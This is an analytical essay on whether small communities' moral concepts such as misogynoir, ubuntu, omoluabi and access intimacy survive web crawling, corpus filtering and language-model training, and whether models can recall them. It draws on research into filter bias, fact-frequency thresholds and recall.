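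Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared 7,613 languages on two scores. The first combines the number of native speakers with how well the language is passing to children and how much institutional support it has. The second combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They call about 2,000 languages "Invisible Giants" because these score above the median on the first and below it on the second. Javanese has 69 million speakers but little presence online, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large online presence. The abstract says the 2,000 languages have millions of speakers, but this can't be true of each one, since only about 400 languages in the world have a million or more. The mismatch between the two scores exists, but many of the languages in this group are quite small.

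A corpus can contain little text in a language and still contain text about that language's concepts. Much of the scholarship on omoluabi is in English, and a model could learn a definition from it. But the model would lack examples of ordinary use, such as an obituary that calls a man an omoluabi and lists what he did to earn the name, or a quarrel over whether a politician deserves it. On Rachel Fraser's account, a concept consists of the inferences people make with it, and people make those inferences in texts like these.

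### The crawl

Most open corpora start with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies part of the public web. Its crawler follows links from page to page, so it can miss pages that few others link to. It can't get past a login, and it skips sites whose owners opt out. It also misses blogs that their authors deleted before it reached them.

Google researchers made the C4 corpus from the April 2019 web crawl and used it to train a model called T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* and estimated that 92 per cent of its pages date from 2011 to 2019, so an online discussion that died out in 2005 would have left little trace. For every 10,000 pages on servers in the United States, the corpus had about 340 on servers in India and 3 on servers in Nigeria. These figures understate Nigerian writing, since many Nigerian sites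 rent servers abroad, but hosting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Corpus builders also remove duplicates. If forty blogs repost the same manifesto, the corpus may keep only one copy. A sentence quoted in forty articles usually stays in all of them, because the text around it differs. Mia Mingus's definition of access intimacy appears mostly as a quotation, so it would probably lose a smaller share of its copies than a petition or a chain post.

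### Filters, from word lists to quality scores

The English part of the 2019 crawl held 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4 kept 156 billion. Most of the cuts removed material such as very short pages and placeholder text. The builders also dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist of "dirty" words, a list originally written to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

The blocklist removed about 30 million pages, which made up 8 per cent of the remaining pages but held 21 per cent of the remaining tokens. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as the ones it kept. A long page has more chances to include a forbidden word, so a long, careful essay was more likely to be removed than a short notice. The list includes "sex", so the filter would have dropped any article on Caster Semenya that mentioned the dispute over her sex, including one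 by Moya Bailey.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. They also used a program that estimates which variety of English a text is in. The blocklist had removed 42 per cent of the pages that the program labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2 per cent of those it labelled white-aligned. Pages containing words for sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

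Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list and three other filters on a crawl from 2024. The list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people the list would remove. The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but its results are more mixed. A list of slurs flagged 3.5 per cent of transgender mentions and 5.7 per cent of cisgender ones. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. That suggests the filters are crude, though two readers can't represent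 the groups concerned.

Corpus builders now rely more on quality filters, which score a page by how closely it resembles text the builders consider good. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines whose pages such filters favour. The researchers took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site and where, and then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Five filters scored resemblance to reference text such as Wikipedia, one applied simple rules on features such as length and repetition, and four checked that the page was in English.

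The resemblance filters sorted pages partly by topic. If a developer had kept only the tenth of pages most like Wikipedia, 26 per cent of the pages about research and universities would have survived. A filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 21 per cent of the topic group labelled "blog" when it cut the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. Personal sites did better than organisations' sites on nearly every filter, partly because so many organisations' pages are product lists. A disability activist's essay on her own site therefore has some advantage, and it may fare better than the "blog" figure suggests if it reads like an article.

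The language checks tended to give low scores to English pages from Asia, partly because these contain local names or passages in another language. One check was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and didn't measure race or gender. An English page that quotes long passages of Ifa verse in Yoruba could plausibly get low scores for the same reason, though their evidence is strongest for Asia.

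More recent corpora are often stricter. Deas and colleagues used a similar program to Dodge's to find the share of documents in African American Language in each corpus:

| Corpus | How it selects pages | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | light filtering, with scores for users to apply | 0.18% |
| C4 without the blocklist | simple rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | simple rules and the blocklist | 0.07% |
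| FineWeb | rules tuned on test scores | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | a classifier that picks out useful-looking text | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | a classifier that picks out educational text from FineWeb | 0.0009% |

The program learned from tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, so the true shares are probably lower. The corpora also cover different years. But FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, and its share is about one-thirtieth as large, which is hard to explain by anything except the educational filter.

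Deas and colleagues also compared how the 16 filters scored mainstream and African American English from the same collection, and 13 favoured the mainstream text. Two of the other three were trained with Wikipedia among their examples of good writing.

Quality filters may now do more than abuse filters to keep some vocabularies out of training text. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected real sentences that use queer slang and tested how well small models predicted them. A model trained on the open corpus Dolma tended to do worse on slang terms whose sentences scored low on Dolma's quality filter. Dolma's toxicity scores showed no such pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best, because chatty sentences could be hard to predict and score low on quality even if no filter had removed anything.

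These studies measure dialect, slang and mentions of groups, not moral concepts. A quality filter would easily pass an essay that explains misogynoir in academic English, but it might remove a thread in which Black women use the word to talk about their week. If so, filtering changes which kinds of text about a concept remain more than it changes whether the concept appears at all.

### Members, outsiders and opponents

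A count of how often "misogynoir" appears in a corpus would not distinguish between very different kinds of pages. Some come from Black women who use the word for things that happen to them. Others come from journalists, lexicographers and diversity trainers who explain it to newcomers, or from people who think the word is ridiculous and put it in scare quotes.

Members' posts, dictionary entries and hostile posts can all teach a model that "misogynoir" has something to do with Black women and sexism, but they teach it to infer different things. In a member's post, the writer calls particular treatment misogynoir and concludes from this what should happen next. A dictionary entry gives the definition and perhaps one stock example. In a hostile post, the writer thinks less of someone for using the word. A model that learned mainly from hostile posts could define misogynoir correctly while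 associating it with people who complain too much.

The best evidence on authorship again concerns dialect. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with training in linguistics read texts from C4. The readers judged 51 per cent of the texts with features of African American Language unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from corporate social media accounts imitating the style to sell things, or from forum users exaggerating it. A community's fashionable words may be even less reliable evidence of who wrote a text, since words are much easier to copy than grammar.

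It is hard to tell from a text which group its writer belongs to. Veloso and colleagues began with 197,958 sentences from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts that matched their slang list, but most used the word in its ordinary sense, such as "mother" for a parent. They used a language model to pick out likely matches, checked 5,973 by hand and kept 3,405. Volunteers then largely agreed with the main annotator on what a word meant. They agreed much less on whether the writer belonged to the group, with a score of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three readers in the C4 study agreed more on whether a writer was a native speaker, scoring about 0.62 on a different measure. Perhaps people who know a community well can judge this, or perhaps grammar is a better clue to who the author is than slang.

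Who wrote the text seems to affect the model. Veloso and colleagues further trained a billion-parameter model on their harmless sentences, many of them from queer speakers, and it then scored lower on a test of prejudice against queer people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. A model trained on text without misogynoir may struggle to recognise a new insult as a case of it.

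### How an open index could sort the uses of "misogynoir"

Anyone can search some corpora. What's in My Big Data, from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, counts and searches text across several open corpora. Infini-gram, from researchers there and at the University of Washington, finds exact phrases in trillions of tokens. It stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where "access intimacy" begins are in one block. To find the start of that block, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks which half the start must be in, and repeats the process on that half. With 2 trillion positions, this takes about 41 steps, and finding the end of the block takes another 41. The distance between the start and the end is the number of times the phrase appears.

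The count shows only how many times the string occurs. But the index also links to the documents, so a researcher could have people read a random sample of pages that contain "misogynoir". Black women who use the word should be among the readers. Since readers disagree so much about who an author is, they would do better to record whether the author applies the word from experience, explains it, or mocks it. Running the same search on the unfiltered corpus would show which of these pages the filters removed. The figures here are invented to show what such a study might find.

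| What the page does with "misogynoir" | Pages before filtering | Pages after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Applies it from experience | 8,000 | 4,800 |
| Explains or reports it | 22,800 | 22,000 |
| Mocks or attacks it | 5,600 | 5,200 |
| Only lists or repeats it | 8,400 | 8,000 |
| Total | 44,800 | 40,000 |

Filtering would have removed 11 per cent of all the pages but 40 per cent of those in which people use the word about their own lives, so the totals alone would understate the harm. The sample has to be large enough to show this. If readers labelled 400 of the 40,000 remaining pages and put 48 in the first row, the estimate for that row would be 4,800 pages, plus or minus about 1,300.

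Searching for the word "misogynoir" would still miss pages that describe it without naming it, though an embedding search like those Kay and colleagues sketch and Stranisci and colleagues suggest would find some of them. A bigger limitation is that the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their corpora. Nikhil Kandpal and co-authors found that separately collected web corpora cover much the same facts, so an open corpus is a reasonable stand-in. But nobody outside the companies can check how their filters treat a particular community.

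### Why many small vocabularies get through

The optimists have a strong reply, because a concept needs only some of its text to survive. Scholars, encyclopedias and activists' own sites put many small vocabularies on pages that crawlers and filters tend to keep. Wikipedia was among the 25 websites with the most text in C4, and so were the academic publishers Springer, Frontiers and PLOS. The quality filters that Lucy and colleagues tested often favoured research pages. A concept that has reached a journal article or an encyclopedia is therefore likely to be in a web corpus, probably several times.

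Ubuntu is almost certainly well covered, because court judgments, philosophy journals and decades of South African public debate discuss it in English. Misogynoir is covered nearly as well, since the word is now well known, though the text that reaches a corpus probably leans towards explaining it. Omoluabi is covered too, but because academic treatments so often start from Wande Abimbola's work, a corpus may have many summaries of the same list of virtues and few arguments between ordinary speakers about who counts as an omoluabi.

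Access intimacy benefits least from large corpora. Its main text is one public blog post, and the term also appears in disability studies, lectures and the websites of a few organisations. All of this is in English and on the open web, so some of it very likely gets into a large corpus. But there is far less of it than there is for the other vocabularies, so the loss would matter more if a crawler or filter happened to exclude one source.

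All four concepts had an advantage that many others lack, because people find examples of little-known moral ideas by reading, usually in English and online. The examples they choose have therefore already avoided most of the ways a concept can be lost before it reaches the training text. The Khyang speakers in the Bangladeshi fieldwork presumably have words for a good neighbour and a shameful bargain, but an outsider who wanted to discuss those words would have to ask the speakers.

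## How often a concept must appear before a model stores it

Even if a few hundred pages that explain access intimacy get past the filters, the model still has to store something from them during training. Each passage changes the model's shared parameters only slightly, and later passages can undo the change. The second premise of the optimistic argument, encoding, therefore depends on how many passages a model needs to store a concept. Published figures range from 12 to about 4,000, partly because people use the word "threshold" for three different measurements.

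With a hard cut-off of 100 appearances, a model would store a fact that appears 101 times but not one that appears 99 times. With a smooth curve, the chance of a right answer rises gradually with the count, and people often quote the count at which that chance reaches one half. A model will still get some much rarer facts right and some much more common facts wrong. Other researchers look at the model's internal calculations and report how often facts of one type, such as countries and their capitals, must appear before one simple formula can reproduce the model's answers for the whole type. A model may answer well even if no such formula reproduces its answers.

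Nearly all the evidence concerns facts that link two names, like Dante and Florence. Most researchers test whether a model has stored such a fact by asking it a question or giving it a sentence to finish. A correct answer can show that it has, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it hasn't, because the question may have failed to bring the fact out.

### Counting the documents behind a question

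In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried to link a model's knowledge to its training text. They started with quiz questions, such as which city Dante was born in. A program labelled the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text, so that different names for Dante counted as the same person. Any document that mentioned both Dante and Florence counted as relevant to that question.

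This method is rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something useful.

The researchers then compared the counts with the answers of several models. The largest was BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 matching documents to above 55 per cent on questions with about 10,000. The middle rows of this table are interpolations that assume a straight line between the two reported figures when the count is on a logarithmic scale. This gives a rise of ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in matching documents.

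| Matching documents | Correct answers, BLOOM-176B | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | reported |
| 100 | about 35% | interpolated |
| 1,000 | about 45% | interpolated |
| 10,000 | above 55% | reported |

Only a third of matching documents gave the answer, so 100 matches correspond to roughly 33 pages that did. A fact with 200 such pages would have about 600 matches, and the same line would put BLOOM's accuracy at about 43 per cent. The table shows no threshold count at which a model goes from not knowing a fact to knowing it.

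Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could see the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. They also trained two copies of a smaller model, with 4.8 billion parameters. One was trained on the whole C4 web corpus, and the other on C4 without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. The second copy did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. This is good evidence that those documents cause the model to know the answers. Both copies did badly on rare facts, so the experiment is little evidence of what a model can learn from twenty documents.

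The number of documents that mention only one of the two names, such as Dante without Florence, was a much weaker predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. Among pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, it no longer predicted correct answers. If moral concepts behave similarly, thousands of posts with the hashtag #misogynoir and no explanation would teach a model little about what the word means.

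Kandpal and colleagues also compared four large English pretraining corpora and a copy of English Wikipedia. For each collection, they ranked the quiz questions by the number of matching documents. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A concept that is rare in one company's corpus is therefore unlikely to be common in another's.

### What later models changed

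Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated BLOOM's results to larger models. They estimated that a model of the same kind would need more than a quintillion parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. That is several hundred thousand times the size of today's largest open models.

The forecast now looks far too pessimistic. It extrapolated from one family of models, trained when the largest corpora had hundreds of billions of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion, so a fact that appeared in ten training documents in 2022 may have appeared in a hundred two years later. Tests in 2026 found that the most capable models encode nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that researchers tried. BLOOM's percentages are therefore out of date, but newer models still do worse on rarer facts.

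### Following facts through training

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model learned 1,197 facts in twelve languages. It used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released both the training text and copies of the model saved at many points during training. In the last copy tested, the share of correct answers rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared in the training text (a correlation of 0.93).

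The best hard cut-off in each language, meaning the document count that most accurately separates the facts the model got right from those it got wrong, was 12 for Spanish, 19 for French, 108 for English and 3,485 for Arabic. The best cut-off depends heavily on which facts are in the test and how the model does on them overall, so these figures don't mean that a fact needs nearly 300 times as much reading in Arabic as in Spanish. In English, the model answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly by an early stage of training and improved little after that. The English cut-off tells us very little, because it was right 82 per cent of the time, and predicting a correct answer every time would have been right about 80 per cent of the time.

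The model got 384 Catalan facts right even though they fell below the Catalan cut-off. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to the model having learned the same fact in English. This transfer was limited and worked mostly for relations that involve names. It could help a model connect the word "omoluabi" in a Yoruba sentence with an English article about it, but it is much less likely to teach the model the judgements that Yoruba speakers make with the word. None of the twelve languages in the study was African.

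Other researchers have fitted a smooth curve instead. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact. They then gave the models several versions of a statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is" followed by different cities, and checked whether the true version got the highest probability. This is closer to a test of encoding than an open question is, because the right answer is always among the options. Their fitted curve is

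chance of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where x is the number of sentences and α measures how quickly a model learns from each one. With no sentences at all the curve gives 12 per cent, since a model can guess or work the answer out from related facts. For the model that learned fastest, with an α of 0.12, the chance reaches a half at about 110 sentences. For the slowest, with an α of 0.084, it takes roughly 800. Both were reading the same text, so even a midpoint describes a model as much as it describes a fact.

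These midpoints are only approximate. For the fastest learner, the curve predicts 78 per cent accuracy at 100,000 sentences, but the model scored 85 per cent on all facts with 1,024 or more sentences. The eight models got 26 to 33 per cent of facts below that count right, and 79 to 89 per cent of facts at or above it. This looks like a cut-off at 1,024 only because the researchers split the facts into two groups there.

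A model can also lose a fact it has learned. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled every mention of each person, place or thing, including pronouns. They tested one model every 20,000 training steps. It learned 8 per cent of the facts that appeared only one to ten times, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that appeared more than a thousand times. How often a fact appears clearly matters, but it is not the only factor.

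Part of the explanation may be how a passage refers to its subject. Among facts that appeared more than a thousand times, the model had more often stored those whose passages used full names rather than "he" or "the team". This is a correlation, and it did not hold for the rarest facts. It may still matter for moral concepts, because writers often name an idea once and then call it "this" or "that feeling". An essay could discuss access intimacy for ten paragraphs and use the term only in the first.

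Gottesman and colleagues also put false statements in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and found that the model was more likely to repeat them when the true fact had appeared rarely in training. A user who confidently misdescribes a rare concept may therefore get agreement instead of a correction. The model may also readily accept a correction from a community member, at least for the rest of that conversation.

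Studies conflict on whether larger models learn more rare facts. In Christoph and colleagues' tests, models of around 400 million parameters beat those of around 200 million mainly on rarer facts. Gottesman and colleagues' larger models improved on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly at all on rarer ones. The difference may arise because models can score on multiple-choice tests with partial knowledge. All of these models are tiny compared with the ones people use now, so neither result settles the question for current models.

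### When a simple internal formula appears

Some of the most quotable figures come from research into how models represent facts internally. While a language model reads a sentence, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. When the sentence is "Miles Davis plays the", a list for "Miles Davis" goes through many layers of calculation and ends up as a list that makes "trumpet" the likely next word. For some kinds of fact, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

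o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list of numbers for the musician partway through the model, o is the final list that leads to the instrument, W is a fixed table of numbers, and b is a fixed list. The same W and b work for nearly every musician. Researchers call this a linear representation.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated such formulas for 24 kinds of fact. To test a formula, they used it to change the list for Miles Davis so that the model would say "guitar". If more than nine in ten such edits worked, they counted the representation as nearly perfectly linear. It was consistently this good once the two halves of each fact appeared together often enough in training, at the following averages:

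| Model | Parameters | Average joint appearances |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

Good formulas sometimes formed at lower averages. The stage of training made little difference, because a kind of fact that was common enough early in training usually had its formula by then.

A model may not need 1,000 pages to store a concept, because the figures are averages over all the facts of one kind. The capital of a small country may appear far less often and still fit the formula. A model can also do well without the formula. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and only 44 per cent of the edits worked, but OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when given a few examples.

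This work is also hard to apply to morality. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations and left others for later work. Countries and their capitals form about two hundred pairs that share a relation, so it makes sense to look for one formula that covers them all. "Access intimacy" doesn't obviously belong to a similar set of pairs. Researchers could look for a formula linking terms to the people who coined them, such as "access intimacy" to Mia Mingus and "misogynoir" to Moya Bailey. Finding one would show that the model stores who coined each term, but not that it stores what the terms mean.

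### How many facts fit in a model

A model can also store only a limited amount of information, which is measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Identifying one of 500 equally likely founding years takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Using invented facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Other researchers estimated about 3.6, so people often quote a range of 2 to 4.

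At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 to 4 trillion bits. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has roughly 70 trillion characters, and a common estimate is that English carries about one bit per character, so the model could store only about 3 to 6 per cent of the corpus. This calculation is crude because much web text is repeated, and repeated text needs storing only once.

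Minority moral concepts would need very little of this capacity. Ten thousand of them, each with a 1,500-word explanation, come to about 90 million characters. At one bit per character and 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take 45 million parameters, or less than 0.005% of the model. So size alone doesn't stop a large model from storing every small moral vocabulary that anyone has written about. But training doesn't reserve capacity for these concepts, so they compete with everything else in the corpus, most of which appears far more often.

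*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) measures how far language models' knowledge extends into obscure facts. Li collected 1,400 questions that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. He sorted them into seven tiers of obscurity by testing six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that can answer it, and the questions that all six got wrong make up the seventh tier.

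He then gave the questions to 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size alone accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in their scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points, so doubling a model added about 5. Among small models the gains were mostly on easy questions, and among larger ones they were on the middle tiers, where a tenfold increase added up to 30 points. In the seventh tier the typical model got about 8 per cent right and the best got about 22 to 28 per cent, including some lucky guesses.

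Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no detectable difference in how many facts newer and older models stored once he took size into account. Reasoning improved quickly over the same period. Models may therefore need to be bigger, not just better trained, to gain rare moral knowledge.

These results need some caution. A first version of the test penalised wrong answers, and Li revised it after two outside readers found problems with the scoring. He says that a coding agent, Claude, did the planning, experiments and writing under his direction. The test also counts a refusal as ignorance. On the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent. The older model did not necessarily know more, since post-training could have made the newer one more cautious.

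Li's most useful conclusion for moral concepts is that a model's ability to learn a rare item depends on "effective mention frequency", the number of documents that state a particular fact clearly and attach it to the right name. He looked at 345 computer scientists and found that citations and a related measure of academic impact explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how many models recognised them. Models recognised researchers known for a popular tool much more often, because tutorials and blog posts kept repeating their names. They also recognised 45 per cent of researchers with distinctive names but only 23 per cent of those with common East Asian names, even after he allowed for citations.

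This measure would count pages that explain what access intimacy means, but not pages that only list it among recommended reading. Even for the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models answered 73 per cent of questions about names correctly but only 47 per cent of questions about founding years, because most pages that mention a famous bridge, for example, don't give the year it opened.

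Li begins with an example from a small community. The Linux user group at his university runs a yearly hacking contest called Hackergame. In May 2024 GPT-4o could identify the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones from 2023. The improvement is encouraging for the optimists, but GPT-4o's answers are a warning that a leading model can recognize a name and still make up the details.

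### Slang, the nearest evidence on community words

Slang is closer to moral vocabulary, because it often consists of familiar words that a particular group has given new meanings. "Blazing" can mean excellent in American slang and angry in British slang. For *Toward Informal Language Processing* (2024), Sun, Hu and colleagues collected thousands of sentences containing slang from the subtitles of 100 British and American films. They tested whether models could detect slang in a sentence and then identify which words were slang.

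Without special training on the task, GPT-4 scored 84.4 at detecting whether a sentence contained slang and 64.1 at identifying which words were slang. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of slang uses a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The word score is lower partly because the GPT models had trouble following the instructions for labelling each word.

Most models did better on British slang than on American slang. This is surprising if only the amount of text matters, because there is far more American English online. But Sun and colleagues tested only 574 sentences for this comparison and didn't count how often the words appear in training data. Film slang is also meant for a mass audience, whereas the queer slang that Veloso and colleagues tested is closer to a small community's vocabulary. Recognising slang is easier than explaining it, and neither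 study gives a count that could serve as a threshold.

### A name to memorise and a meaning to rebuild

The studies of facts may make moral concepts look harder to store than they are. The founding year of a museum is useful for testing memory because nothing else predicts it. The name "access intimacy" is also partly arbitrary, since Mingus could have chosen another, but the feeling it refers to involves things that come up in billions of sentences, such as closeness, relief, disability, and being tired of asking for help.

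The following argument is reasoning from how training works, and none of the studies above tested it:

1. Storing something costs roughly as much as it surprises the model. If a model would already give the right answer a probability p, it needs about log₂(1/p) further bits to be sure of it.
2. An ordinary fact about a museum surprises the model almost completely, apart from what it can guess about when museums tend to open.
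3. The meaning of a moral term surprises it less. The words in the name may suggest the meaning, and the sentences that explain it use ideas the model already has.
4. A moral concept should therefore need fewer passages than a founding year that is equally rare, and most of what the model needs to remember is which combination of familiar ideas the name refers to.

For example, if the name alone narrows the meaning down to 16 equally likely readings, the model needs 4 more bits to pick the right one. If an unfamiliar word could mean any of 100,000 ideas, the model needs about 17 bits. The counts of 16 and 100,000 are invented to illustrate how much a transparent name could help.

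The argument also fits research on writing criteria, which found that how often a criterion's name appeared did not predict when a model acquired the criterion. A model can learn an idea from passages that never name it, so it may also learn moral concepts that are rarely named.

But the argument has a serious weakness, because a model can rebuild from common ideas only the part of a concept that resembles them. The more original part has to come from passages about the concept itself. For example, Mingus says that two people can try to make something accessible, fail, and still have access intimacy, which the words "access" and "intimacy" don't suggest. A model without that detail might tell someone that an evening when such efforts failed can't have involved access intimacy, and the explanation would sound sensible.

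It is harder to test whether a model has stored a moral concept than whether it has stored a fact. A wrong founding year is plainly an error, but a plausible account of a moral term may be either remembered or guessed from the name. Guessing is more likely when the term competes with more common ideas. For example, popular writing about intimacy between couples is so abundant that a model could easily use it to fill in whatever it doesn't remember about a related term.

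### How the argument fares on four concepts

The four examples differ in how much of a concept's meaning someone could guess from its name and how much a model would have to learn from text about it.

| Concept | What the name alone suggests | What a model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Misogynoir | misogyny, and the French for "black" | that the word is for Black women and not all women of colour; who coined it |
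| Ubuntu | nothing in English, apart from the operating system | its link to humanness and the proverb; the disputes over what it requires |
| Omoluabi | nothing, without some Yoruba | its link to good character; why money and titles are not enough |
| Access intimacy | some kind of closeness connected with access | that the access is a disabled person's; that a stranger can provide it; that it can survive failure |

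Misogynoir fits the argument best. A model that knows "misogyny" and a little French could nearly define the word without seeing it explained. But the word itself doesn't show that Bailey restricts it to Black women, so the model has to learn that from text, and there is plenty of text that covers it. The model also has to learn what is distinctive about the combination of racism and sexism, as in the coverage of Caster Semenya, because knowing about each separately isn't enough.

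An English reader cannot guess the meaning of ubuntu from the word itself. A model that has learned some Zulu or Xhosa can connect it with *umuntu*, a person, and *abantu*, people. Otherwise it has to memorise what the word means. Ubuntu is written about so often that any large model has almost certainly stored the concept. The danger is that a model could still produce a pleasant account of ubuntu using only the large English literature on community, kindness and harmony. Such an account might well leave out the arguments over whether ubuntu can ground individual rights and whether a single principle can capture it.

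Omoluabi has an even less transparent name, but a model that links it to good character can guess much of the rest. Truthfulness, courage, respect and hard work appear in lists of virtues from all over the world, so a model could list them without knowing what is specific to the Yoruba concept. A better test would be to ask the model what a wealthy man with a chieftaincy title could do to show that he is not an omoluabi, and compare its answer with what Yoruba speakers say.

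Access intimacy is the hardest of the four to predict. Its name uses common words, which should make its meaning easy to store, but they suggest several wrong readings. These include the intimacy of someone with access to your private life, and disabled people's access to romantic and sexual relationships, which has its own literature. A model needs some text by or about Mingus to choose the correct meaning, and none of the studies counted such pages.

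Researchers could test whether a model has stored a concept or is guessing by asking it about invented terms such as "access tenderness". If its explanations of these were as confident and detailed as its explanation of access intimacy, the latter would be weak evidence that it had stored the concept. Researchers could also compare the probabilities it assigns to a true statement, such as that access intimacy can arise with a stranger, and to a false one that sounds equally natural, such as that it takes years to develop. With an open corpus, they could repeat these tests on a few hundred moral terms and plot the results against the number of pages that explain each one. This would be the first direct measurement of how often a moral concept must appear before a model stores it.

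## Asking by name and asking by description

Suppose Mia Mingus's post was in the corpus and training stored its main idea. The woman with the considerate colleague describes him to a chatbot and asks whether there is a word for the closeness she feels. Recall, the third premise of the optimistic argument, holds that the model can now produce "access intimacy".

Someone who had seen the term "access intimacy" in a comment thread could ask what it means. This is a forward question, in which a person gives the name and asks for the meaning. The woman doesn't know the term, so she has to ask a reverse question, describing the meaning to get the name. Both questions draw on the same knowledge, but language models answer reverse questions less reliably.

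### Empty shelves and lost keys

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts that it stored but can't produce (lost keys). They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI to find out which cause more of the errors.

The test for whether a model has encoded a fact recreates the setting in which the model probably learned it. For example, one test uses the Wikipedia article about Love and Money, a Scottish band that started in 1985. The model receives the article's opening, which lists three musicians from an earlier band, Friends Again, and stops just before the name of the bassist who joined them. The model has to supply the name, Bobby Paterson. In another version, the same passage ends with a question about the bassist. The model answers each version eight times without thinking, meaning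 that it generates no text before its answer. If more than half of its answers to either version are right, leaving aside vague ones, the model counts as having encoded the fact.

Knowing a fact is harder, because the model no longer gets the passage. It has to answer two questions about which bassist formed Love and Money with the three members of Friends Again, one worded formally and one casually, and another two about which band Paterson formed with them. The model knows the fact only if it gets each of the four questions right more than half the time. Calderon and colleagues call it a recall failure when the model has encoded a fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.

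Their benchmark has 2,150 facts, all from Wikipedia, which developers are very likely to include in training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text, wrote the questions, and used web search to discard any with more than one possible answer. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking allowed |
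|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent without thinking and 11 to 12 per cent with thinking. Most of their errors were therefore failures to recall facts they had encoded. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 on all three measures, so a newer model doesn't always have better access to facts.

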